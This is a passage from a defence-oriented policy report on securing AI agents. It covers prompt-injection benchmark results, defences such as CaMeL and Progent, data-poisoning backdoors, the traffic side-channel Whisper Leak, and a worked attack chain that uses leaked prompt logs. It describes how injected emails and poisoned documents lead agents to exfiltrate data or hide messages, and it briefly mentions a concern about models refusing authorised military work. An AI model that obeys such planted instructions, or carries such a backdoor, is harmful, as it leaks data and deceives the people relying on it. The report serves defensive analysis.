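### Tests of recent commercial models

Large commercial models now receive similar training, and several groups measured the results in 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes simulated legal work, and *INFUSE* (2026) compares 19 models. VentureBeat and The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* both report figures from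 Anthropic's own publications.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 of all attempts |
| Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 of all attempts |
| Legal work (*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Legal work (*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*) | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3 |
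| Legal work (*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*) | GPT-5.4 | 58.1 |
| Mixed tasks (*INFUSE*) | Average across models | 19.6 |
| On-screen work without added safeguards (VentureBeat) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 on the first attempt, 78.6 by the 200th |
| Gray Swan test (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 within 15 attempts |

The rows measure different things. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker making 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time. In the competition, the chance varied by scenario, and participants got Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out the harmful action in 13 of 37 scenarios. An official learns more from the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* attempts succeeds than from the success rate per attempt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses this measure to test Gemini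 4 Argon and other models, but with the filters around the Gemini models switched off. An agency would also need results for the complete product with its filters on.

The competition may overstate the danger because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider attacking a government assistant would have to guess these details, unless they had leaked. But the participants also usually had to hide the attack from the user. In one example, a marketing email got the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, which looked ordinary to the user.

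Attack success also depends heavily on the type of task. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat, but most attackers eventually succeeded against it in on-screen work. In the legal tests, one of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of a confidential email, and it worked on the older GPT-5.2 up to 88.2 per cent of the time. An agency that lets agents send email should give that result more weight than an average over many tasks.

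Anthropic's newer results are much better. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but the tests used Anthropic's own software, and Claude is not on GenAI.mil. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published only one prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and that Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. The defence department can therefore learn less from developers' reports about the models it uses than about Claude.

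A failed attack can still disrupt work. In the INFUSE tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 8.4 per cent of injected instructions, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack. An adversary who cannot steal anything might still slow down an office by filling its mailbox with injected text.

Automated scoring also adds uncertainty. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) scored 14,560 runs of an agent in two ways. The two methods gave similar rates of full success, 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but one classed more than three times as many runs as partial compliance as the other did.

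### Human approval

Many products ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, but there is little evidence on how well this stops injection. Li and colleagues could not measure it because their agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and were told to carry on without it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that an attacker can also try to deceive the person approving, and that frequent requests cause approval fatigue, which makes people less likely to read each one closely.

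Approval works best if the person checks the action itself rather than the agent's account of it, which could repeat an attacker's lie. If an agent asks to "send the schedule to the contractor", the screen should show the full address, text and any attachments, taken directly from the request to the email program. A full record of the agent's steps would in principle also reveal an attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

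### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

Some designs accept that the model may be deceived and limit the effect. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best known. Suppose an officer asks it to send a list of overdue vehicles to a named sergeant:

1. A model reads only the officer's request and writes a short program with the necessary steps.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs a detail from a document, it gives the document to a second model that has no tools.
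3. The software tags each detail with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks the tags against its rules.

An instruction hidden in a maintenance report cannot add a step to the program, because the program is written before the second model reads the report. The instruction could still make the second model return a false vehicle number.

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a widely used test called AgentDojo, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and none of the attacks succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, citing CaMeL's own paper, report that it used about 2.8 times as many tokens. But in the AgentDyn tests, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so the fact that it also let no attacks through means little.

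Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts, whereas all 60 in AgentDyn do, and CaMeL's fixed program cannot handle such changes. AgentDyn's developers had an interest in the result because they also built DRIFT, a competing design that did better in their tests. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent without any defence. Much government work, such as compiling the same maintenance list every Monday, may suit a fixed plan better than the AgentDyn tasks do.

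Progent is a less strict design that checks each tool request against a set of rules, which a language model writes and updates for the task. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds similar protections, tested it on a small open model. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack written to mislead the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, though the researchers say that this attack may have been weak. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. The results have not been peer-reviewed.

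The table compares the defences. Because the tests differ, the figures are only a rough guide.

| Defence | Success of attacks adapted to it | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text or repeating the request | Above 95 per cent | Small |
| Filters | 71 to above 90 per cent | From almost none to a complete loss, depending on the filter |
| Training (Meta SecAlign) | 96 per cent | Small |
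| Human approval | No good measurement | Interruptions and fatigue |
| CaMeL | No independent measurement | 7 percentage points lost in AgentDojo, all tasks in AgentDyn |
| Progent | 2.6 per cent in one small test | Completed tasks fell from 45 to 26 per cent |

Fixed rules outside the model are the most promising basis for a secure system, but researchers have not yet attacked them as hard as they have attacked filters and training. The CaMeL paper also shows that its system can leak information indirectly, for example through the errors a program produces. For now, an agency can use filters and a well-trained model to make successful attacks rarer, and fixed rules to limit what a successful attack can do.

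### Agents built by staff

These choices are harder when staff build the agents themselves. No security office could review each of the roughly 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by hand, so most of the protection has to come from the platform's default settings.

A transport office might build an agent to answer contractors' questions. The agent reads a shared mailbox, searches the brigade's maintenance records and sends replies, so it combines untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. Someone posing as a contractor could send an email that makes the agent reply with the readiness figures of every unit in the brigade.

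Each agent needs its own identity and a named owner, so that the logs show which agent acted and for whom. When it works for a particular person, it should be able to do only what that person and the agent are both allowed to do. A captain who may read personnel files could not get them through an agent that lacks that permission, and she would see only her own battalion's records if that is all she may see, even when the agent may search the whole brigade's. An agent that runs with its builder's rights would give all its users the builder's access, just as a shared service account would. The platform should also suspend an agent when its owner changes jobs, until someone else takes responsibility for it.

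Least privilege means removing every tool the agent does not need, but an agent may need different tools at different moments. David C recommends a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After opening a contractor's email, the transport agent could look up only information the contractor is allowed to see. The surrounding software has to enforce the rule by withdrawing the other tools, because the model might follow an instruction to ignore it.

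The office can keep the agent more useful by dividing the work between two models. The first, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a form with a vehicle number, a date and a type of request chosen from a list. Ordinary software checks the form and passes it to the second model, which searches the records but never sees the email. A vehicle number is too short and rigid to hold an instruction, but a free-text box for "notes" would let the attacker's words through again. An outsider could still give someone else's vehicle number, so the software should also check that the sender's contract covers that vehicle.

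Saved text needs the same care. If an agent stores part of an email in a project, any instruction injected into that text may affect conversations weeks later. Narisetty and colleagues count stored memory and other agents' output as untrusted, along with email and web pages. The platform should keep the "untrusted" label on the text wherever an agent copies it.

To avoid approval fatigue, the platform should ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. It might use these defaults:

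| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Search records that the user may read | Allow |
| Draft a reply | Allow, but a person sends it |
| Send a message within the unit | Allow, with a limit on the number per hour |
| Send anything outside the unit, or change or delete a record | A person checks the recipient and the full content |
| Gain new permissions or connect to a new service | Block, unless an administrator makes the change |

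An agent can reveal private data through an email, the words of a web search, a calendar invitation, a shared file or the web address of an image. The platform should block outside addresses by default and allow only those on an approved list. Approved services still need attention, because an attacker may be able to read what an agent posts on a permitted public website.

Data on a classified network with no internet connection can still leak to people inside the network who are not entitled to see it. For example, an agent could copy details of one operation into a folder open to the whole headquarters.

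Closing the outward channels does not stop an attacker from falsifying an answer. The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves this problem unsolved. If a planted document makes an assistant report that a damaged bridge is safe, no data leaves the system and no tool does anything unusual. The assistant can help users notice such errors by showing the passage behind each important claim, with its author and origin.

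## Choosing a supplier and checking the model

Fixed rules limit what a deceived model can do, but an agency also depends on the companies that make and run the model. These companies may be able to read prompts, change the model or withdraw it. An attacker may also have tampered with the model before the agency received it.

### Three ways to obtain a model

An agency can use a commercial model in a government cloud, as GenAI.mil does. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on its own machines, or use a model built for defence. The table shows who usually has control in each case, though contracts and technical design can change this.

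| | Commercial model in a government cloud | Open-weight model on government machines | Model built for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read prompts | The agency's administrators, and any cloud or model company staff with access | The agency's administrators | Administrators at the agency or the contractor that runs it |
| Who can change the model | The model company makes new versions, and the contract settles who installs them | The agency | The agency or the contractor that built it |
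| Who can see logs | The agency, and the cloud company if its staff have access | The agency | The agency, and any contractor that runs it |
| Who can cut off service | The cloud company, the model company or the government | The agency | The agency, or a contractor that hosts it |

More than one company may help supply a commercial model. In November 2024 Anthropic began offering Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to Open's *The Claude War*. An agency that gets Claude this way has to ask all three companies what their staff can see and change.

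An open-weight model gives the agency the most control over its own copy. Bondarenko and colleagues report that a senior physician at a Swedish hospital group that is testing GPT-SW3 emphasises the value of complete control over the model. But the agency has to supply the computers, install updates and find faults itself. Attackers can also download the same weights and practise attacks on them.

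### Who can switch off a commercial model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about this question. After the company refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department designated it a supply chain risk. In a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon had deployed and could not see or control what the model did.

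Two courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful and found that the department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold another designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority cited the danger of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. It also thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's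 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic's claim and the appeals court's concern are compatible. A company with no connection to a deployed model cannot switch it off, but the model will still refuse the tasks its developer trained it to refuse, and the next version may refuse more. An agency can test each version for such refusals on the agency's own tasks before deployment, and keep the old version running until the new one passes.

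In this case the customer, the Pentagon, ended the service and is removing Claude from its systems. An agency needs a replacement whichever side ends the service, so it should store its documents, standing instructions and agents in forms that another model can use.

### Commercial or separate military models

Commercial developers spread their costs over many customers, so an agency can use a more capable model than it could afford to train alone. According to Open, the Pentagon awarded four companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Brazil has set aside the same amount to develop one national model, according to Bondarenko and colleagues. Commercial suppliers also maintain their products, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak without customers having to install anything. Commercial suppliers can also deliver quickly. ChatGPT Mil took about seven months from the start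 of work to launch, whereas a new model would need training data, computing power and specialist staff before the same approval process could begin.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the armed forces may need to separate their systems from commercial models. Military systems normally require traceability, which means documenting every part from its origin onwards. Khlaaf and colleagues say commercial models lack it because developers train them on web text from unknown sources and on ratings from workers whom the buyer cannot identify. Any of the writers or workers could plant harmful material. Adversaries can also study the public version of a model to prepare attacks on the military one, and military fine-tuning may not remove the weaknesses they find.

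Khlaaf and colleagues focus mainly on surveillance and selecting targets, where errors can kill civilians. They accept that a separate model would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract its training data. They recommend assessing whether developers can build one without any commercial sources.

The argument for a separate model is more convincing for targeting than for office work. A separate model would be as vulnerable to prompt injection as a commercial one, because it would also process instructions and data as one stream. If its developers used web text to match commercial models, they would lose the traceability that justified the project.

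A smaller model trained on documented sources might still suit narrow tasks. Bondarenko and colleagues report that BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, sometimes outscored better-known models on Bulgarian school exams. An agency could use a commercial model to draft letters and one with documented sources for work where a planted fault could kill people.

### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

An attacker who poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. For example, poisoned documents might teach a model to leave armoured vehicles out of a summary whenever a report contains a certain code word. The model would summarise all other reports correctly, so it would pass ordinary tests.

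Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years, and the testers would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

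The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained an extract from an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To see whether the amount of clean text mattered, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

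The backdoor was harmless and, when it worked, made the model produce gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This result matters most to an agency that trains on its own documents, because a dishonest employee or contractor could add the poisoned examples. Such an agency should record who contributed each document and have a second person approve each batch.

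The study does not show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial assistant. The models trained from scratch were not given the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether backdoors survive it. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. More complex behaviours, such as an agent quietly changing one figure in a report, may need more documents. The researchers also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's selection and filters.

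*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) tested a behaviour that would be more useful to an attacker by poisoning a model so that it misclassified security alerts. A backdoor like this in an agent that defends a network could hide an intrusion from the people who rely on the agent.

### What signatures and records prove

A digital signature, a bill of materials and a provenance record help an agency check where a model came from. To create a signature, the supplier uses software to calculate a number from the model file, called a fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. The supplier signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the agency checks the signature with the matching public key. A bill of materials lists a product's components, and a provenance record describes how the supplier made it.

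| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed file | Someone with the supplier's key signed exactly this file | The file was sound when signed, or nobody had stolen the key |
| Bill of materials | Which software, models and datasets the supplier says it used | The list is complete, or every component is harmless |
| Provenance record | Who says they trained the model, when, and with which data and code | The account is true, or the data contained no poison |

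Suppose a supplier unknowingly collects 250 poisoned documents in a large set of web pages. It trains a model on them, names the dataset in the bill of materials, records the training accurately and signs the finished file. The records and signature are all genuine, but the model may still have a backdoor. Nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so the agency also has to test the model and limit what it can do.

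Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials are still useful. A signature reveals whether someone swapped a file during delivery. If researchers later discover that a dataset was poisoned, provenance records show which models were trained on it. The appeals court allowed the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Claude in their defence work, and a bill of materials can help the department find Claude in their products. Anthropic has argued that such a designation cannot legally affect contractors' work for other customers.

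In the Tailoring Guide, DoD already asks for some of this evidence. The assessment of a model should include a software bill of materials and integrity checks, and the authorisation file should record the model's source and training background. DoD also asks for scans, but the scans it describes look for known software vulnerabilities, such as a flawed program library, and could not detect poisoned behaviour. In a hosted service, the agency may never receive the model file, so an independent assessor would have to check the signature where the model runs.

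### Copies kept by the supplier

A supplier can keep prompts without training on them. Copies may remain in misuse-monitoring logs, crash reports, backups or help-desk messages, and a user who clicks a feedback button may send the supplier a whole conversation. OpenAI's assurance that data on GenAI.mil stay inside the government environment covers where such copies are kept, but not for how long.

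The supplier's support staff may also see the agency's data, because an engineer who repairs a fault may need to read the prompt that caused it. The agency can require that each support session have its approval, a time limit, and a record that the supplier cannot edit.

DoD notes that cloud systems destroy stored data by destroying its encryption keys. If only the agency can release the keys, it can make the encrypted copies unreadable without relying on the supplier to delete them. Encryption does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it, because the software has to decrypt the prompt first.

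### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without breaking its encryption. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), who both work at Microsoft, tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a question.

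Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained software to recognise the topic from it. They then tested the software on versions of the question not used in training.

On a scale where 100 per cent is perfect, the best software scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. The score depended partly on the host. The score for GPT-4o mini was 98.6 per cent on OpenAI's service and 93.4 per cent on Microsoft's. The score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, was 84.0 per cent.

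A spy would be looking for a few conversations among very many. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic, an attacker could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations on 17 models without any false alarms. They projected this from a much smaller test, which included 11,716 unrelated questions. Even if none of those questions had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an attacker who found 20 per cent of the target conversations would get about 13 false alarms for each one found. An intelligence service might accept that, especially if it could watch the same office for months.

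The study covered one topic and single questions, so it does not show how well an attacker could recognise questions about other subjects, such as a port. But staff who work abroad may use networks controlled by a foreign government, which could use the same method to learn that an office has started asking about a particular subject.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini. They chose this model for the comparison because it was vulnerable and the fixes helped it less than they helped most other models.

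| Fix | Attack score before and after (per cent) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each piece | 97.5 to 92.9 | Slightly more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2 to 94.8 | Text appears less smoothly |
| Insert fake pieces at random times | 98.1 to 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, though they work for one of these companies and better methods may appear. An agency could also have its gateway hold each answer until it is complete, so that an observer could measure only the total size and the delay.

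Response times in a shared service can also reveal customers' prompts. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which an attacker inferred other customers' prompts this way, because the server answered faster when it could reuse stored work from a similar prompt. A supplier should therefore not share this stored work between agencies, or between groups within an agency that are not allowed to read each other's documents.

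### Contract terms and the evidence for them

DoD tells its organisations to put security standards into contracts, and the procurement framework that Congress ordered may later standardise some terms. Until then, a buyer has to negotiate them, and each of the supplier's promises needs evidence the buyer can check.

| Term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The supplier does not train on the agency's data and deletes all copies by a set date | A list of every place that stores data, and an audit that searches for a harmless marked sentence after the deadline |
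| Support staff read prompts only with the agency's approval | Access records sent directly to the agency's own logs |
| The supplier announces every change to the model and keeps the old version available while the agency decides on re-approval | Signed fingerprints of each version, and a fixed set of questions that the agency repeats regularly |
| The supplier gives notice before ending the service | A rehearsal in which the agency disconnects the supplier and checks that the model keeps working, or switches to its replacement |
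| The supplier discloses the tasks it has trained the model to refuse | A written list, and test results on the agency's own tasks |
| The supplier documents its training data, components and subcontractors | A bill of materials and provenance records that an independent assessor can inspect |
| The supplier reports a theft of weights, a leak or poisoned data within a fixed time | A named contact and a practice exercise |
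| The service hides traffic patterns and separates customers' stored work | Recordings of encrypted test conversations, and timing tests from two separate accounts |
| The supplier returns the agency's data when the contract ends | A trial export that another product can open, and proof that the supplier has destroyed its keys |

Suppliers may resist some of these terms. Training data can be a trade secret, and a company may have no detailed records of text it collected years ago. An independent assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement could examine whatever records exist. If no records exist, the agency should not use the model for tasks where staff cannot check its answers against another source.

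A model may run normally for a day after the agency disconnects the supplier, then stop because its software cannot renew a licence. A test of whether the model can run without the supplier should therefore last longer than the interval between licence checks.

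## How a leak and a missing rule can combine in an attack

The case below shows how leaked information can make a prompt injection more effective. It is invented, and so are its probabilities.

A headquarters has an assistant, approved for CUI, that searches the staff's shared files, reads a mailbox that receives email from outside suppliers, and can send email. To get help with a fault, a technician exports a week of prompt logs and uploads them to a supplier's support site, where an intruder copies them. From the logs, the intruder can learn that an officer asks every Monday which deliveries are late, how she words the question, and that the assistant usually relies on a weekly movement summary to answer it.

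The intruder writes 20 emails that look like suppliers' corrections to that summary. Each contains an instruction to collect other units' delivery plans and send them to an outside address. When the officer asks her usual question the next Monday, the assistant retrieves one of the emails and follows the instruction. She receives an ordinary answer, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

| Step | Weakness | Absent or vague rule | Who could have stopped it |
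|---|---|---|---|
| The logs get out | They hold full prompts, and one technician can export them | The Tailoring Guide lists no auditing controls for deployed systems | The administrator of the logs |
| An email enters the document store | The software stores outside email with internal files | The Guide does not specify whether a retrieved email counts as input under SI-10 | The system owner, who connected the mailbox |
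| The search retrieves the email | The software ranks passages by meaning, whoever wrote them | The Guide does not mention retrieval | The engineer who set up the search |
| The model obeys the email | It processes instructions and data as one stream | The Guide does not define "Injection Attacks" | The assessor, who could have tested the assistant with planted emails |
| The assistant reaches other units' plans | The search uses a shared service account | AC-6 requires least privilege, but the Guide does not apply it to search accounts | The administrator who created the account |
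| The assistant sends the plans out | It can email any address without approval | The Guide has no rule for an agent's tools | The authorising official, who could have required approval |

### What the leak and the missing rule each add

Suppose the intruder had no logs and had to guess how the staff word their requests. Each email has a 0.5 chance of entering the store. If it does, it has a 0.2 chance of being retrieved, and then a 0.1 chance of being obeyed. An obeyed email has a 0.8 chance of reaching sensitive data and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of sending the data out. The chance that one email completes every step is:

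0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0072, or 0.72 per cent

The chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0072)^20, or about 13 per cent. If the logs make the emails convincing enough to raise the probability of obedience to 0.3, this chance rises to 35 per cent. A rule that stops the assistant from emailing outside addresses without approval might cut the last probability from 0.9 to 0.01. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 20 emails succeeds in each case.

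| | No rule on outgoing email | Rule on outgoing email |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 13 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Leaked logs | 35 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

The leak adds 22 percentage points to the intruder's chance of success when the outward channel is open, but only 0.3 when it is closed. The rule is so effective because it makes one step of the attack 90 times less likely. A filter that halved the chance that the model obeys after the leak would still leave the intruder a 20 per cent chance of success.

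### How realistic the probabilities are

An obedience of 0.1, or 10 per cent, is too high for the best commercial models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a test in which a single attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of Sol, attacks using instructions hidden in material that an agent processes succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time. The 20 emails would succeed about 4 per cent of the time if obedience were 3.1 per cent, and 0.3 per cent of the time if it were 0.2 per cent. A model that resistant could in principle protect the headquarters about as well as the rule on outgoing email.

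However, Claude is not on GenAI.mil, and some models from the families that are there did much worse. The ClawSouls blog post *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* gives attack success rates of 60.8 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 60.5 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, apparently within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 6 per cent chance of success. The post is a weak source, although its figure for another model matches Schneier's. GenAI.mil may also run different versions of these models.

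The leak could help the intruder even more with retrieval. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted a malicious text in each of 11 document collections and checked whether it was among the five passages the search returned. The search never returned the unmodified text. When software added a few words chosen to match a particular question, the search returned the text nearly every time in most collections. Choosing the words cost as little as $0.21 per question.

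In a test on real company emails, Chang and colleagues found that including the user's question in the planted email got it retrieved every time in most of the attacks they tried. The attacker has to know or guess the question, and a prompt log records its exact wording. If the leaked logs raised retrieval from 0.2 to 0.9 and obedience to 0.3 in the invented case, the chance of success with 20 emails would be 87 per cent. With the outward channel closed, it would be about 2 per cent.

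Chang and colleagues tested the attack only on software that searches by meaning. They did not test systems that also match exact words or use a second program to reorder the results, and either feature might stop the attack. The chosen words also worked less well when the attacker prepared them for a different search model from the one the system used, and in one pairing the search retrieved only 10 per cent of the planted texts.

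A harmless-looking leak can reveal internal wording. In July 2026 the Pentagon published a photograph of a Navy officer using Gemini, with his name and part of a prompt visible on the screen. The prompt appeared to ask for help building an agent "to create a war". IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* cites an unnamed official who said "WAR" stood for Weekly Action Report, a standard weekly summary of work. An attacker could use such an abbreviation to make a planted document look routine, though there is no sign that anyone did.

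### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the five probabilities is valid as long as each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The calculation for 20 emails also assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently. But similar emails go through the same model, filter and settings, so whatever stops one email may also stop the others.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the model follows the instructions in every email it retrieves and a 70 per cent chance that it follows none. Each email is as likely to succeed as before, but the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds falls from 35 to 23 per cent. Sending 200 emails cannot raise that chance above 30 per cent, whereas it would reach 99 per cent if each email succeeded or failed independently.

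Published tests show some of this effect. Single attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, and the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent. If the attempts were independent, it would have been 38 per cent. Against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7 per cent of single attempts succeeded, as did 63 per cent of attackers who had 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With independent attempts, 99 per cent of those attackers would have succeeded.

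Other links between the steps help the attacker. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a planted document stays in the store and can affect every user whose question retrieves it. If ten officers each ask a question with a 20 per cent chance of retrieving the document, the chance that at least one of them retrieves it is 89 per cent. An attacker who can tell which emails failed can also improve the next ones.

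The assistant's design can also change the odds. In the email tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o ran a planted program at most 4 per cent of the time as a single agent. When several agents shared the work, it ran the program and gave away private access keys up to 80 per cent of the time. They suggest that the agent running the program trusted it because it came from another agent. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result shows that an official cannot apply a probability measured on one design to another.

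The invented probabilities are therefore useful for comparing defences, but they cannot predict how often a real attack would succeed.

### Who might attack

NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers threats from foreign states, criminals, political activists and insiders. States and their proxies tend to have the most money and skill. NCSC-IE counts staff who use unapproved AI tools as a possible insider threat, even if they mean no harm.

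| Attacker | Likely aim | Access needed for the invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Plans, readiness figures and long-term access | An email address that the mailbox accepts, and logs stolen from the agency or a supplier |
| Criminals | Data to sell, or fraudulent payments | The same, though they might buy the logs from another thief |
| Insider | Revenge, money or help for a foreign service | An ordinary staff account and permission to save shared files |

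An outsider can attempt the attack without the logs, but would have to guess what staff ask. An insider already knows the internal wording and can put a document straight into the store. If every planted document enters the store and obedience is 0.3, an insider would need only five documents for a 20 per cent chance of success. The insider might still attack through the assistant, because a colleague with wider access could trigger the planted instruction, but the document store would probably record who saved the file.

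Sensitive information can also leak without a spy or thief. Cody recalls in Foreign Policy In Focus that military enthusiasts repeatedly posted restricted material on the forums of the video game War Thunder to win arguments about weapons.

On a classified network with no outside email, the outsider would lose the easiest way in. The attack would then need an insider, a compromised supplier or a document that staff had transferred from another network.

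### How AI lowers the cost of attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks without human help. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, and counts tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends, but AISI could not measure their limits precisely because they completed nearly all the longest tasks.

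AISI also simulates attacks on whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. These simulations are easier than many real attacks because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. But developers have released more capable models since then.

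Models can save attackers a lot of time on some tasks. Digital Today, citing AISI's results, reports that GPT-5.5 worked out how an unfamiliar program functioned in just over ten minutes, a task that might take an expert 12 hours. Attackers can also get better results by letting a model work for longer. In another study, AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only after it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million.

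The most direct evidence on cost comes from AISI's attack on a test copy of its own research platform, which had the same defences as the real one. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, found a way to reach other users' data by combining five steps, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the activity, and a more advanced one detected some of it.

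The £150 does not include the staff time to set up the test, and the model had a starting point that an outsider would have to obtain first. Defenders can use the same methods, as AISI did when it found and repaired the fault. Even so, a model could now do some of the work in the invented attack cheaply, such as sorting thousands of leaked prompts, identifying the questions staff ask each week and writing 20 believable supplier emails.

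### What has happened to government systems

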